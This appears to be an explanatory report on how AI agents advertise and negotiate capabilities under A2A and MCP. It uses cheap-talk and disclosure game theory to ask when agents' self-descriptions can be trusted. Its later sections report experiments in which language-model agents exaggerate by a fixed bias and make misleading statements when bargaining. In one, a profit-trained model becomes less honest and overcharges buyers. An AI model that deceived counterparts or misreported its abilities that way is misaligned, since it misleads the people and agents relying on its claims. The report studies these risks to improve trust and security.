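# Capability negotiation between AI agents and the risk of unearned trust

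## How AI agents advertise and agree on capabilities

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that chooses its own steps to complete a task, such as searching, calling other software, filling in forms and sometimes spending money. Agents from different makers now pass work to one another. To do this, they must first agree on which version of a common protocol to use, and with which features and security protections, a process called capability negotiation. It relies largely on what the company behind each agent claims about it, and the receiving side can check only some of those claims. An agent that appears competent is given work, along with data, money and access. The central question is whether an agent can falsely claim an ability, or pretend not to support a security protection, and so gain authority that nobody meant to give it.

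Suppose a traveller asks a personal AI agent to book two nights in Lisbon for at most €400. The traveller is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The traveller's agent is the host agent, because it chooses which other agents get the work. It finds a hotel's booking agent, reads the hotel's published description of it, chooses it over a couple of others, and hands over the task along with the dates, the traveller's name and permission to spend up to the limit. Passing on a task with some of one's own authority is called delegation. The host agent has never dealt with this hotel before and chose its agent mainly because of a description the hotel wrote.

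### Ability and authority

"Capability" can mean ability or authority, and the two are easily confused. Ability is what an agent can do, such as translate a contract or book a room, and authority is what it is allowed to do or access, such as spend money or read a file. The hotel's agent may be able to charge €4,000 to a credit card but have authority to charge only €400. In computer security, "capability" has long meant an unforgeable token that carries a permission, so a security engineer may hear "authority" where an agent developer means "ability". Here, a capability claim is an agent's statement about its own abilities or the protocol features it supports. Making such a claim does not give the agent any authority, which somebody still has to grant.

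Authentication also needs to be distinguished from authorization. Authentication establishes who an agent is, while authorization determines what it may do. On the web, a server returns a 401 error when a client's login credentials are missing or invalid, and a 403 when it recognises the client but the client lacks permission. Neither check shows whether the hotel's agent can do the job and will do it as described, which is what the traveller's agent most needs to know.

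### An A2A exchange, from card to task

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that agents use to find each other and hand over tasks. Google announced it on 9 April 2025 and gave it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, according to *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026). Version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026, and the project moved into the Agentic AI Foundation that August, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers. By November 2026, the stable version was 1.0.1 and version 1.1 was a release candidate.

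A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets the rules of the exchange. Like most internet standards, it uses MUST for an absolute requirement, SHOULD for a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason, and MAY for an option. These words show which checks every A2A system has to make and which ones depend on the developer's diligence. In this exchange, the traveller's agent is the client and the hotel's agent is the server, or remote agent.

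The host agent begins by fetching the hotel's agent card, a machine-readable file that describes an agent's identity, skills, addresses and login requirements. An ordinary web request retrieves the card from a fixed path on the hotel's domain, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. A2A Protocol's *Agent Discovery* also covers curated registries, which are catalogues of cards, and manual configuration by a developer. A2A has no standard interface for registries. The fixed path helps only an agent that already has the hotel's domain name. That name must come from a search engine, a catalogue or the traveller, so much of the choice of hotel happens before A2A is used.

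Everything in the card is the hotel's own claim, and the client can confirm only one small part of it at this stage. The client SHOULD validate the server's certificate under TLS, the encryption layer used by secure web addresses. A valid certificate ties the connection to the domain in the address, but it doesn't show that the domain belongs to a good hotel or that its agent can book a room. A registry's curator may have checked further, but A2A lets the curator decide how much to check.

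| Field in the card | What it holds | What a client can check before it sends work |
|---|---|---|
| `name`, `description`, `provider` | Who the agent is and what it is for | The web domain, through the certificate; not the description |
| `skills` | The tasks on offer, in words, tags and sample requests | Nothing, within A2A |
| `supportedInterfaces` | Web addresses, each with a message format and protocol version | Whether the address responds as the card promises |
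| `capabilities` | Optional protocol features and extensions | Whether a feature on the list works |
| `securitySchemes`, `securityRequirements` | How a client must log in | Whether the login succeeds |
| `signatures` | Cryptographic signatures over the card | Whether the card matches the signer's key |

The provider's name, login requirements and signatures are all optional in an agent card. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* reference reduces the card further, to the name, description, interfaces, version and skills, which amount to a self-description and an address.

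The host agent's choice depends mostly on `skills`. Each entry has an identifier, a name, a description and some tags, and it may add sample requests, accepted file formats and its own login requirement. The specification describes a skill as "largely a descriptive concept", a set of behaviours that the agent "is likely to succeed at". Ghumare compares the sample requests to product copy, since a routing agent reads the skills when it decides where to send work. Skills have no fixed vocabulary, and Ghumare (2026) explains in the second part of *A2A v1.0* that a language model or the developer's own routing table must still match tasks to agents. The choice therefore rests mainly on the least formal field. If the hotel's card offers "rooms with free cancellation", the host agent has to interpret the phrase without an agreed definition to hold the hotel to.

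The `capabilities` field is stricter and covers only four things: streaming (live updates over an open connection), push notifications (updates that the remote agent sends to an address the client chooses), extensions, and a fuller card for clients that have logged in. If a client tries to use a feature that the card does not declare, the remote agent MUST return a specific error. When a card declares a feature that the agent lacks, the client usually finds out on first use. Wrongly omitted features are harder to detect, because the client sees the same error whether the hotel's software lacks the feature or the hotel's engineers left it off the card.

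Extensions are additions to the core protocol, each with a web-style identifier. The specification's examples include attaching a location to a message and attaching sources to a research summary. Clients declare the extensions they want in a request header. A card can mark an extension as required, and the remote agent must then refuse a client that does not declare support for it. Both parties are describing themselves, and the header alone does not prove that a client's software follows the extension's rules.

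#### Choosing an interface and logging in

The card lists its interfaces in order of preference, and the host agent takes the first one it can use. Each entry gives a web address, a protocol version and a message format, which A2A calls a binding. The core specification defines three bindings: JSON-RPC, gRPC and plain HTTP with JSON. All bindings must offer the same functions, but an older protocol version may lack features that a newer one has. Ghumare reproduces a sample card that offers each binding at both version 1.0 and version 0.3, so that clients using either version can connect.

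The client then states its version in a header on every request. A server that does not support that version returns an error, and if the header is missing, the server must assume version 0.3. Ghumare fairly sums this up as a published list plus a header, since the two agents do not bargain. The remote agent's operator ranks the options, and the client picks one. The specification requires the card to list addresses and formats accurately, and the client finds out whether it does when it tries to connect.

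The client then logs in. The card can require any of five kinds of credentials: an API key (a secret string that identifies the caller), standard HTTP authentication, OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect, or mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates. The client obtains its credentials outside A2A, perhaps through an account the traveller already has with the hotel chain, and sends them with each request. Under OAuth, a widely used standard for granting limited access, the credential can carry scopes, which are named permissions such as "read bookings".

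A2A protects the hotel with requirements but protects the traveller only with recommendations. The hotel's server MUST authenticate every incoming request against its declared login requirements and MUST run an authorization check on every operation. The hotel decides what this check considers, which may include the skill, the action, the hotel's data policies or the OAuth scopes. The traveller's agent SHOULD validate the hotel's certificate and SHOULD verify at least one signature before it trusts a card, though the hotel MAY leave the card unsigned. This is the usual arrangement on the web, where a shop's server protects its own data and customers rely on the browser's padlock and their own judgement, except that here a language model makes the judgement for the traveller.

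After logging in, the host agent may fetch the extended card if the public one advertises it. The extended card can contain further skills, usage limits or settings for a particular customer. The hotel may show different versions to different clients, so a travel agency's software might see a group-booking skill that an individual's agent does not. The client SHOULD then replace its stored copy of the public card with the extended one until the login session ends. Although the server has checked who the client is and what it may see, nobody has checked the additional skills, which are the hotel's own claims, like those on the public card. The host agent may also now be working from a different description than the one that led it to this hotel.

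#### Sending the task

The host agent now sends a message requesting two nights on specified dates for no more than €400. A2A messages consist of parts, which hold text, files or structured data, and the client can attach free-form metadata. The specification has no dedicated field for a spending limit. The host agent can put the limit in the text or the metadata, and unless an extension gives it a stricter form, the hotel's agent has to read and respect it. Ghumare notes that separate protocols that run beside A2A handle payment.

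The remote agent replies directly or opens a task, a unit of work with its own identifier and a state that both sides can follow. It may pause the task to ask for more information, such as the number of guests the traveller forgot to mention. It may also pause because it needs a credential or somebody's approval, a state called `AUTH_REQUIRED`. The client can then answer, negotiate or refuse. If the client is itself working for another agent, it can pass the request to that agent, so a chain of agents can be left waiting for one decision.

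In A2A, a request for authority becomes explicit at this pause. Ghumare stresses that the change of state grants nothing by itself, and that a credential for one interruption must not be taken to cover later messages in the same task. But much authority is granted without this pause. The traveller's name, dates and budget went out with the first message, based on the card.

The remote agent also decides when to mark the task as complete. It delivers the result as an artifact, A2A's term for an output such as a document or a block of data. If the artifact is a booking confirmation, the host agent can check the dates and price, and the traveller can ring the hotel. The client may have no comparable way to judge a translated contract or a piece of research, in which case the "completed" status is another unverified claim by the remote agent.

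### Opaque execution

A2A's designers intended this, and the specification lists "opaque execution" as a guiding principle. Under this principle, agents cooperate using declared capabilities and the information they exchange, without having to reveal their internal reasoning, plans or tools. The traveller's agent has a card, a task identifier and a sequence of states, but it does not learn which language model runs the hotel's agent, what instructions the hotel gave it, or which other services it contacts to complete the booking.

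This design lets companies connect agents built on different software without revealing their trade secrets, customer data or security arrangements. The hotel can also replace its language model without its partners having to change anything. But the design prevents partners from checking a claim in the most direct way, by inspecting the system that is supposed to have the ability. Even an inspection would not be conclusive, since a hotel could show its partners one set of instructions and run another. Without that access, partners must rely on the other agent's record, a test of its work, or the word of a third party that has examined it. The card has no standard field for past performance or test results.

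### MCP: declarations on every request

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, whereas A2A lets one agent delegate work to another. A hotel could offer its room search as an MCP tool, and the traveller's agent would run the search itself. Many systems will use both protocols. For example, the hotel's booking agent can accept tasks over A2A and consult the reservation database over MCP.

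Through the revision of 25 November 2025, an MCP connection opened with a handshake in which client and server exchanged versions and features, and they worked from that agreement for the rest of the session. The revision of 28 July 2026 removed both the handshake and the session. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement gives reliability and scale as the reasons, because any copy of a server can handle any request if no server has to remember an earlier exchange.

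Each request therefore carries its own declarations. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and recommends including the name and version of the client software. A server must reject a request that lacks a required field. The new rules also forbid the server to rely on earlier requests over the same connection for the client's version, capabilities or identity. This makes each message complete in itself, but there is no longer an opening agreement against which either side could compare a later declaration.

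A client can learn a server's features in advance by calling `server/discover`, which is optional for clients but which every server must implement. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) specifies that the reply contains the versions and features the server supports, the name of its software and, optionally, plain-language guidance for language models on how to use it. Clients can also send a request without this step. If the server does not accept the request's version, it returns an error listing the versions it does accept. Model Context Protocol's page on versions then lets the client choose one of these or report the problem to the user. Model Context Protocol handles optional extensions similarly, with each party listing the ones it supports.

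Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* requires a server to send the same error whether it does not recognize a version or its operator has chosen not to support it. Operators have honest reasons to retire a version, so the rule is sensible. But the client learns only which versions the server will accept, not which ones the software could handle. It therefore cannot tell from the error whether the server is understating what it can do.

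MCP's documentation states that the names and versions of client and server software are "self-reported by the sender and are not verified by the protocol", and that developers should not rely on them for security decisions. This warning does not cover capability declarations, and could hardly do so, because they exist to change behaviour. A server must not use a feature that the client has not declared, and if a request cannot proceed without that feature, the server must return an error that lists what is missing. MCP handles permission separately, through an authorization framework for connections over HTTP.

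### Negotiating the protocol itself

A2A and MCP define the protocol in advance and let agents choose among versions and options. The Agent Network Protocol, an open-source project, lets agents negotiate the protocol itself. In its "meta-protocol" layer, two agents discuss in natural language what they need to exchange and in what format, agree on a protocol, and can then generate the code to handle it. A separate layer handles identity with decentralized identifiers, a web standard that lets an agent prove control of an identifier with a cryptographic key.

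This approach is flexible because the traveller's agent and the hotel's agent can work out a format for bookings if they don't already share one. However, they then propose the rules of the exchange as they go along. An engineer can find out in advance which protections an A2A conversation will have by reading the specification and the card, but can't do this for a protocol that the agents have yet to devise.

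### Older designs and a fuller proposal

In the contract net protocol, which Smith introduced in 1980, a manager agent announces a task, contractor agents bid for it, and the manager awards it to one of them. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, later gave the scheme standard message formats. According to Huang, Sheriff and colleagues (2025) in *Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)*, both versions assumed fairly uniform agents with known interfaces, and FIPA's relied on agents to report their own capabilities. A2A's card also relies on self-reporting, but on the open web, where the agents don't know each other.

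Huang and colleagues propose a ten-step negotiation protocol. It defines a capability as a formal record containing a description, inputs, outputs, operating limits and security requirements. The requesting agent queries a directory, the Agent Name Service, for agents with the capabilities it needs, then ranks the candidates by compatibility, credentials, reputation, cost and risk. It asks the top candidates for a secure session, they reply with their security settings and detailed capabilities, and the parties set up encrypted channels. The requester accepts one provider and rejects the rest. The chosen provider signs a binding commitment to deliver specific capabilities on agreed terms, and the work begins. Afterwards, the requester commits to the result or aborts, and the participants update the directory, including the provider's reputation.

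For the traveller, this would turn "rooms with free cancellation" from an advertising claim into a signed commitment with terms. That is an improvement, because a hotel that broke its word would leave evidence. It does less to show whether an agent can do what it promises. The proposal defines a capability attestation as cryptographic proof that an agent has a capability and can deliver it to a stated quality. But a digital signature, as the same paper defines it, establishes only who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. An incompetent translator can validly sign a promise of excellent translation, so trust in an attestation should depend on how the agent's ability was tested.

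Huang and colleagues support the design with a threat analysis, a worked example about document translation and an open-source reference implementation. They also criticize A2A for addressing neither the discovery nor the verification of capabilities. The criticism about discovery is now out of date, since version 1.0 of A2A specifies the card and how to find it in some detail. A client can also verify who signed a card, but A2A still has no procedure for testing whether an agent has the skills its card lists.

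### Adoption in late 2026

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is widely used. With the July 2026 release, the MCP team reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits, and more than a billion total downloads each for the TypeScript and Python versions. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but they indicate that the software is in routine use.

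Estimates of A2A's adoption depend on what is counted. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* measures support from organizations. Rijo's November 2026 overview lists Google Cloud, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry among the platforms with native support, alongside business-software companies such as Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow, but finds that only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A. These figures can all be right, because a company can back a standard or offer it to customers without running its own agents on it. Software for version 1.0 also arrived unevenly. According to Ghumare, the JavaScript kit reached general release on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification froze.

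While cataloguing agent cards for the directory APIs.io, Kin Lane, a specialist in software interfaces, found that most published cards do not follow the A2A standard (Lane, 2026, *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*). A host agent searching the open web for a hotel may therefore have to handle a nonstandard card before it can consider whether the hotel's claims are true. Its developer has to decide whether the agent should reject such a card or use whatever it can read.

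## When a claim about ability can be believed

The traveller's agent picked the Lisbon hotel's agent largely because of a description the hotel wrote. Economists have studied situations like this since the early 1980s, in which an informed party makes a claim, another party has to act on it, and the two want somewhat different things. Whether the claim deserves belief depends on how far the two parties' interests differ, and on whether a party without the ability could have made the same claim.

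Suppose the traveller now needs a rental contract translated from Portuguese. Several companies run translation agents, and each company knows how often its own agent translates a contract correctly. The traveller's agent (the client) can judge the translation agents only by the companies' agent cards. In game theory terms, the company is the sender and the client is the receiver.

### Claims that cost nothing

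Cheap talk is a claim that the sender can make without effort or expense and the receiver cannot check. The skills on an A2A agent card are close to pure cheap talk, since a company can add "legal translation" in a few seconds and the protocol has no test for it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the model from which most later work starts. A sender learns the value of some quantity and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects both. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the sender in effect divides the range of possible values into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true value. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplies a correct version, so the theorem still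 holds.

In a special case simple enough to work by hand, the translation agent's ability, θ, is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The client chooses how demanding a job to hand over, a, and does best when a = θ. The company does best when a = θ + b, where b is its bias toward a somewhat more demanding and better-paid job than its agent merits. The client's loss is (a − θ)² and the company's loss is (a − θ − b)².

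Exact reports cannot stay reliable if the bias is above zero. If the client believed each report, a company with θ = 0.5 and b = 0.1 would report 0.6 and get exactly the job it wanted. A client that understood this would subtract 0.1, the company would then add 0.2, and so on until the client could learn nothing from the reports. Coarse reports avoid this problem because a company that wanted to look slightly better would have to claim to be in a much higher group, and would then get a job too hard for its agent.

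A company whose ability lies exactly on the boundary t between two intervals must be indifferent between their messages, or the boundary would move. The client responds to each message with the midpoint of its interval, so the company's ideal job, t + b, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. This makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. The lengths add up to 1, so with N intervals the shortest has length (1 − 2N(N−1)b)/N. That length must be positive, so the number of distinguishable messages is the largest N for which 2N(N−1)b is below 1.

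With b = 0.1, the expression gives 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the company can send only two. The shorter interval has length (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3. Companies with ability below 0.3 in effect call their agents "modest" and the rest call them "strong", and the client responds with jobs of difficulty 0.15 and 0.65. A company at exactly 0.3 wants a job of difficulty 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either job. One word of cheap talk reduces the client's average squared error from 0.083 with no information to 0.031.

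With b = 0.25, the expression for two messages equals 1, so it fails the requirement to be below 1. The lower interval shrinks to nothing and the client learns nothing, an outcome economists call babbling. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives the general thresholds: the fourth message disappears when the bias reaches 1/24, the third at 1/12 and the second at 1/4. A client that knows roughly how much a company gains from overselling can therefore work out how much detail to trust in the company's claims.

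Babbling is also possible at any lower bias. If clients ignore every description, companies have no reason to write careful ones, so clients are right to ignore them. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both sides expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most intervals. Their model does not explain how strangers would settle on it.

#### When every company wants to look as good as possible

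The bias model assumes that a company with a weak agent doesn't want the hardest contracts. The company might avoid them because of complaints, refunds or lost repeat business. An agent that meets a client once on the open web may have no such reason to hold back, and its company may want as much work as it can get.

Cheap talk conveys nothing when every company, good or bad, wants as much work as it can get. If one description led the client to hand over more work than another, every company would use it, so the client could learn nothing from reading it. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves this for a model in which all senders want the receiver to cooperate, and adds that any finite number of further rounds of free messages makes no difference. By the same reasoning, a client that interviews a translation agent at length gains nothing if every answer is another free claim.

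The argument assumes that the client ranks companies on a single scale. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) showed that a sender who wants to look good on two abilities can still make credible comparisons between them. Suppose an agent translates contracts and menus, and its two abilities are independent and each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the agent says it is better at contracts, the client's estimate rises from 1/2 to 2/3 for contracts and falls to 1/3 for menus. If it says it is better at menus, the reverse happens. A company that earns the same from both kinds of work has no reason to lie about which is stronger. If the client then hires the agent for its stronger subject, the company also gains from making the comparison, because the client now expects an ability of 2/3 there instead of 1/2.

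*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2018) gives the general condition under which cheap talk helps a sender whose preferences do not depend on the truth. A payoff is securable if some way of releasing information would guarantee the sender at least that much, whatever the information turned out to be. The sender can use cheap talk to get a payoff better than silence would bring exactly when that payoff is securable. In the proof, if a message would bring the sender more than the guaranteed amount, the sender makes it less informative until all messages bring the same payoff. The sender then has no reason to favour any message, so the receiver can believe whichever one arrives.

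Chung and Harbaugh tested a related game with human subjects, in which an expert recommends one of two products and the customer may buy neither. Behaviour largely matched the theory: recommendations worked when the two products were similar enough from the expert's side, and customers partly discounted a recommendation for the product that paid the expert more. For agent cards, this suggests that a company conveys very little by listing twelve skills and praising all of them. It could convey something by ranking them, although the ranking would not show whether the agent's best skill is any good.

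### Claims that come with proof

In 1981, Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a completely different result by changing one assumption. Their senders can withhold information but cannot lie, as Kartik puts it in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. Such claims are verifiable, meaning that the company backs them with evidence that a company without the ability could not produce.

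Suppose translation agents come in three equally common grades, which translate 20, 40 and 90 out of 100 contracts correctly. The client pays €1 per contract for each percentage point of success it expects. Each company can prove its agent's grade at no cost or say nothing.

If all companies stayed silent, the client would expect the average grade, 50, and pay €50. The company at 90 would rather prove its grade and earn €90. The client then knows that a silent company is at 20 or 40, and pays silent companies €30. The company at 40 can earn €40 by proving its grade, so it does too. Only the company at 20 stays silent, and the client pays it €20. This process, known as unravelling, reveals every company's grade even though no rule requires disclosure.

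Unravelling needs evidence that is cheap and that everyone is known to have. Suppose proof costs €25 per contract. The company at 90 still pays for it and keeps €65. The company at 40 would keep only €15, less than the €20 it would earn if the client assumed the worst, so it stays silent. Companies at both lower grades are now silent, and each earns €30.

If proof costs €15, the outcome depends on what the client assumes. If the client treats every silent company as a 20, the company at 40 prefers to prove its grade and keep €25, so only companies at 20 stay silent and the client's assumption is correct. If the client pays silent companies €30, the company at 40 prefers silence, which makes €30 the correct price. Both outcomes are equilibria. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) states the general rule that full unravelling is impossible only when some senders would be worse off disclosing than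 admitting to the worst information. Even when full unravelling is possible, equilibria with partial disclosure may also exist.

Senders may also lack evidence, a case Dye (1985) considered in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. A sender with evidence can reveal the truth or say nothing, as *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) describes the set-up. The receiver cannot tell a sender who is hiding evidence from one who has none. If only half the companies in each grade have a test report in the earlier example with free proof, there are six equally likely cases. The company at 90 with a report discloses it. The five silent cases have grades of 90, 40, 40, 20 and 20, which average 42. A company at 40 that has a report therefore does better to hide it, and a company at 20 earns more than twice what it would if the client knew the truth. Agent markets are probably more like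 this than like Grossman's and Milgrom's, because many honest agents are new and have no record, so bad agents can hide among them.

A company without a test report may still be able to offer something that a worse company could not afford. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) argues that education can reveal a worker's ability even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that able workers find it easier to get. A warranty can do the same for translation agents. Suppose a company promises to pay €100 for each contract its agent gets wrong, and the client assumes that any company making this promise has a grade of 90 and pays it €90 per contract. A company with a grade of 90 would pay out an average of €10 per contract and keep €80. A company with a grade of 40 would pay out €60 and keep €30, less than the €40 it could earn by admitting its grade, and a company with a grade of 20 would do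 worse still. Only the best company therefore offers the warranty, and the client is right to trust it.

The warranty depends on somebody noticing the error and on the company paying. A traveller can easily tell that a room booking has failed, but a tenant may discover a mistranslated clause only after a dispute with the landlord, if at all. Kartik's own model covers the intermediate case, where the sender can lie but loses something by doing so. Nearly all senders then overstate their quality, and the receiver has to discount what they claim.

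### Proving that an ability is missing

In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (1986), Green and Laffont model senders who can tell some lies but not others, because the truth limits which messages they can send. Cheap talk is the extreme case in which the same messages are available whatever the truth is.

A high score on a test shows that an agent has at least that much ability, because an agent that can get only 20 contracts right can't score 90 unless the questions leaked, it was very lucky or another system did the work. A low score doesn't set an upper limit on ability, since an agent that can get 90 right can also get 40 or 20 right by making mistakes on purpose. A missing score doesn't set an upper limit either.

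Companies' ability to score low on purpose does no harm while they want to look able. The three translation companies can each prove they are at least as good as their grades, so unravelling still happens. But if a company gained by looking unable, all three could produce a score of 20, and the client would learn nothing from it.

An agent can show that it supports digital signatures by signing something with the right key. It has no comparable way to show that it doesn't support them, because software that can sign can also decline to. MCP uses the same error for versions a server doesn't know and versions it has switched off, so a client can't tell which is the case. More detailed error messages wouldn't help much, because a server could send any of them whether or not it was true.

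Designers of rules for bargaining and auctions usually consider only rules under which everyone does best by telling the truth, because these can achieve any outcome that other rules can. Green and Laffont showed that this shortcut can fail when only some lies are possible. It remains valid if, whenever A can pass for B and B can pass for C, A can also pass for C. Understating an ability meets this condition, since an agent with ability 90 can pass for a 40, an agent with ability 40 can pass for a 20, and the agent with ability 90 can also pass for a 20 directly. A rule is then truthful as long as an agent never gets more by proving less.

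In capability negotiation, an agent that claims not to support a protection should not get any access it would have been refused with the protection in place. Where evidence is missing, the client should assume whatever is least favourable to the agent's interests. It should assume that an agent that shows no evidence of a skill lacks it, and that an agent that says it lacks a protection may well have it.

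This hurts honest agents. A capable newcomer without a test report looks like an incompetent one, and an old system that really lacks a protection looks like a new one with the protection switched off. In the example with missing reports, a client that paid every silent company €20 would underpay on average, since their true average is 42. Not knowing which companies are good may be acceptable when the client is assigning a translation job, because it can pay the average and accept some bad work. Averaging over mistakes is harder when the client is deciding whether to hand over a password or access to a bank account.

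### Experiments with language models

The models above assume that both sides work out their interests correctly and expect each other to do the same. Language models may not behave this way, and researchers have begun to measure how much their behavior differs.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, note that A2A and MCP standardize how agents exchange messages but do not guarantee the quality of the bargains they strike. They wrote bargaining and auction rules as formats for A2A messages and designed a checking layer that rejects messages that break the rules before they reach the other agent. They ran 30 trials per condition with each of two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout. The short test program printed in the paper connects the models directly, without A2A servers, so the results are more about how the models behave under such rules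 than about the protocol itself.

In the bargaining task, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good twice as highly as the second, and the other had the opposite preferences. Giving each agent all of its preferred good produces a joint value of 400, while splitting both goods evenly produces 300, or 75% of the maximum. In free conversation, Llama 3.1 reached agreement in 90% of trials and Llama 4 Scout in 93%. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three failed Llama 3.1 conversations and found that two were agreements their software had missed. With fixed message formats, both models always agreed. Across all conditions, the average agreement was worth only 75% to 84% of the maximum, so the agents often did little better than an even split. The checking layer made results more consistent but did not reliably improve them. It cut the standard deviation from 0.152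 to 0.083 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.066 to 0.058 for Llama 4 Scout.

The auction task tests honesty more directly. Three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90 and submitted secret bids. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. Under this rule, no bid can do better than bidding one's true value. The agent with the highest value won every time with both models. With Llama 4 Scout it bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials, while with Llama 3.1 it did so in only 1 of 30, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a rule that makes honesty the best strategy does not ensure honest bids, and that a company could change its agent's honesty by replacing the model.

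That conclusion is reasonable, but the inaccurate bids were harmless in this case. If the agent in second place bids 65, any winning bid above 65 gives the same result at the same price, so Llama 3.1's imprecision made no difference to its outcome. Both sides also always ran the same model, whereas A2A is largely meant to connect different ones. A third task, in which three agents had to divide up jobs, produced one agreement in 24 attempts, and the researchers treat it as a failed experiment.

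*Information Bargaining* (2025) also found differences between models. It screened five models on persuasion problems, most of which had known theoretical solutions. Only OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 matched the theory closely enough for the researchers to use them in the rest of the study. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

#### Exaggeration by a fixed amount

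Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, had language models play the sender in the Crawford–Sobel game, with the same uniform and quadratic assumptions as in the translation example. They told each model the true value, the bias and the payoff rule, and asked for a message. The full study covers eight models and 39,569 calls. They measured how much the messages revealed on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), and left one model out of the averages because it so often ignored the required format.

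| Bias b | Messages possible in equilibrium | Information revealed in equilibrium | Information the models revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but always far more than it allows. They typically reported the true value plus the bias, rather than a vague category. They behaved almost the same whether they were told to maximize their own payoff or to be honest.

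The models' messages were informative because the receiver in the experiment was a statistical procedure that had learned from their earlier messages how reports related to the truth. It could therefore subtract the exaggeration without being misled. A client that meets a company for the first time has no such record. If the company added the fixed amount b to the true value θ and the client took the number literally, the client would choose a = θ + b, which is the company's favourite outcome.

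Some of the models could play the game better than they did. When the researchers told them how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other four never did. To test whether the reasoning models were calculating or just complying, the researchers then gave them an impossible number of intervals. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the true intervals with any frequency, in 9% to 35% of messages. Being vague would not have helped the models anyway. With the correct hint, their own losses rose in 29 of 32 comparisons because the receiver did not respond strategically. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that the experiment does not show what these models would do when vagueness benefits them.

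#### Bargaining with a hidden price

Models are less candid when they bargain. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had pairs of agents haggle over cheap goods such as rice and soap for up to six rounds. Each round, both agents sent a message and an offer at the same time, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price. Each agent had a private limit, the most it would pay or the least it would accept. In some trials, one agent also knew the other's limit, while the other knew only a range. Five models each played 80 trials per condition against copies of themselves.

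Another language model, which had access to both limits, rated the agents from 0 to 4. The better-informed agents scored between 1.01 and 1.26 for honesty, where 1 means misleading but technically true statements. The uninformed agents scored between 2.25 and 2.69 for credulity, somewhat more trusting than the midpoint. A second judge model distinguished misleading statements from lies differently, so the exact scores deserve less weight than the pattern.

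The misleading statements did not benefit the agents that made them. Standard bargaining theory predicts that the informed side will take most of the gains, but the uninformed side did better with all five models. Uninformed agents opened with offers beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of trials, compared with 5% to 7% when both limits were known, and the informed agents then made concessions. Allowing only offers, without messages, cut the uninformed buyer's advantage by about half for GPT-5.2 but barely changed the uninformed seller's. Most of the effect therefore came from the offers rather than the messages.

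This changed when the researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it only for profit, with no term for deception. Prices moved sharply in the trained agent's favour, and its honesty score fell by 0.35 points when it was the buyer and by up to 0.72 when it was the seller. In one set of trials, the trained sellers pushed the average price above what the goods were worth to the buyer. The result comes from one small model, and larger ones may not respond to the same degree. But a company that tunes its sales agent on revenue would be applying much the same kind of reward, and an observer could not tell this from the agent card.

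#### When clients could have worked out whom to trust

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) studied a market in which customers cannot judge the service even after receiving it, much as the traveller cannot judge a translation. GPT-5.1 played both the experts and the customers. Each customer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both kinds. A solved problem was worth 10 to the customer, and staying out of the market was worth 1.6.

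In one version, customers could verify which treatment they received, so experts could not bill for the expensive one and deliver the cheap one, but experts could still choose the wrong treatment. In theory, customers should look for experts who earn the same margin on both treatments, because those experts have no reason to cheat. Competition should then make all experts honest and double the market's total income from 12 to 24.

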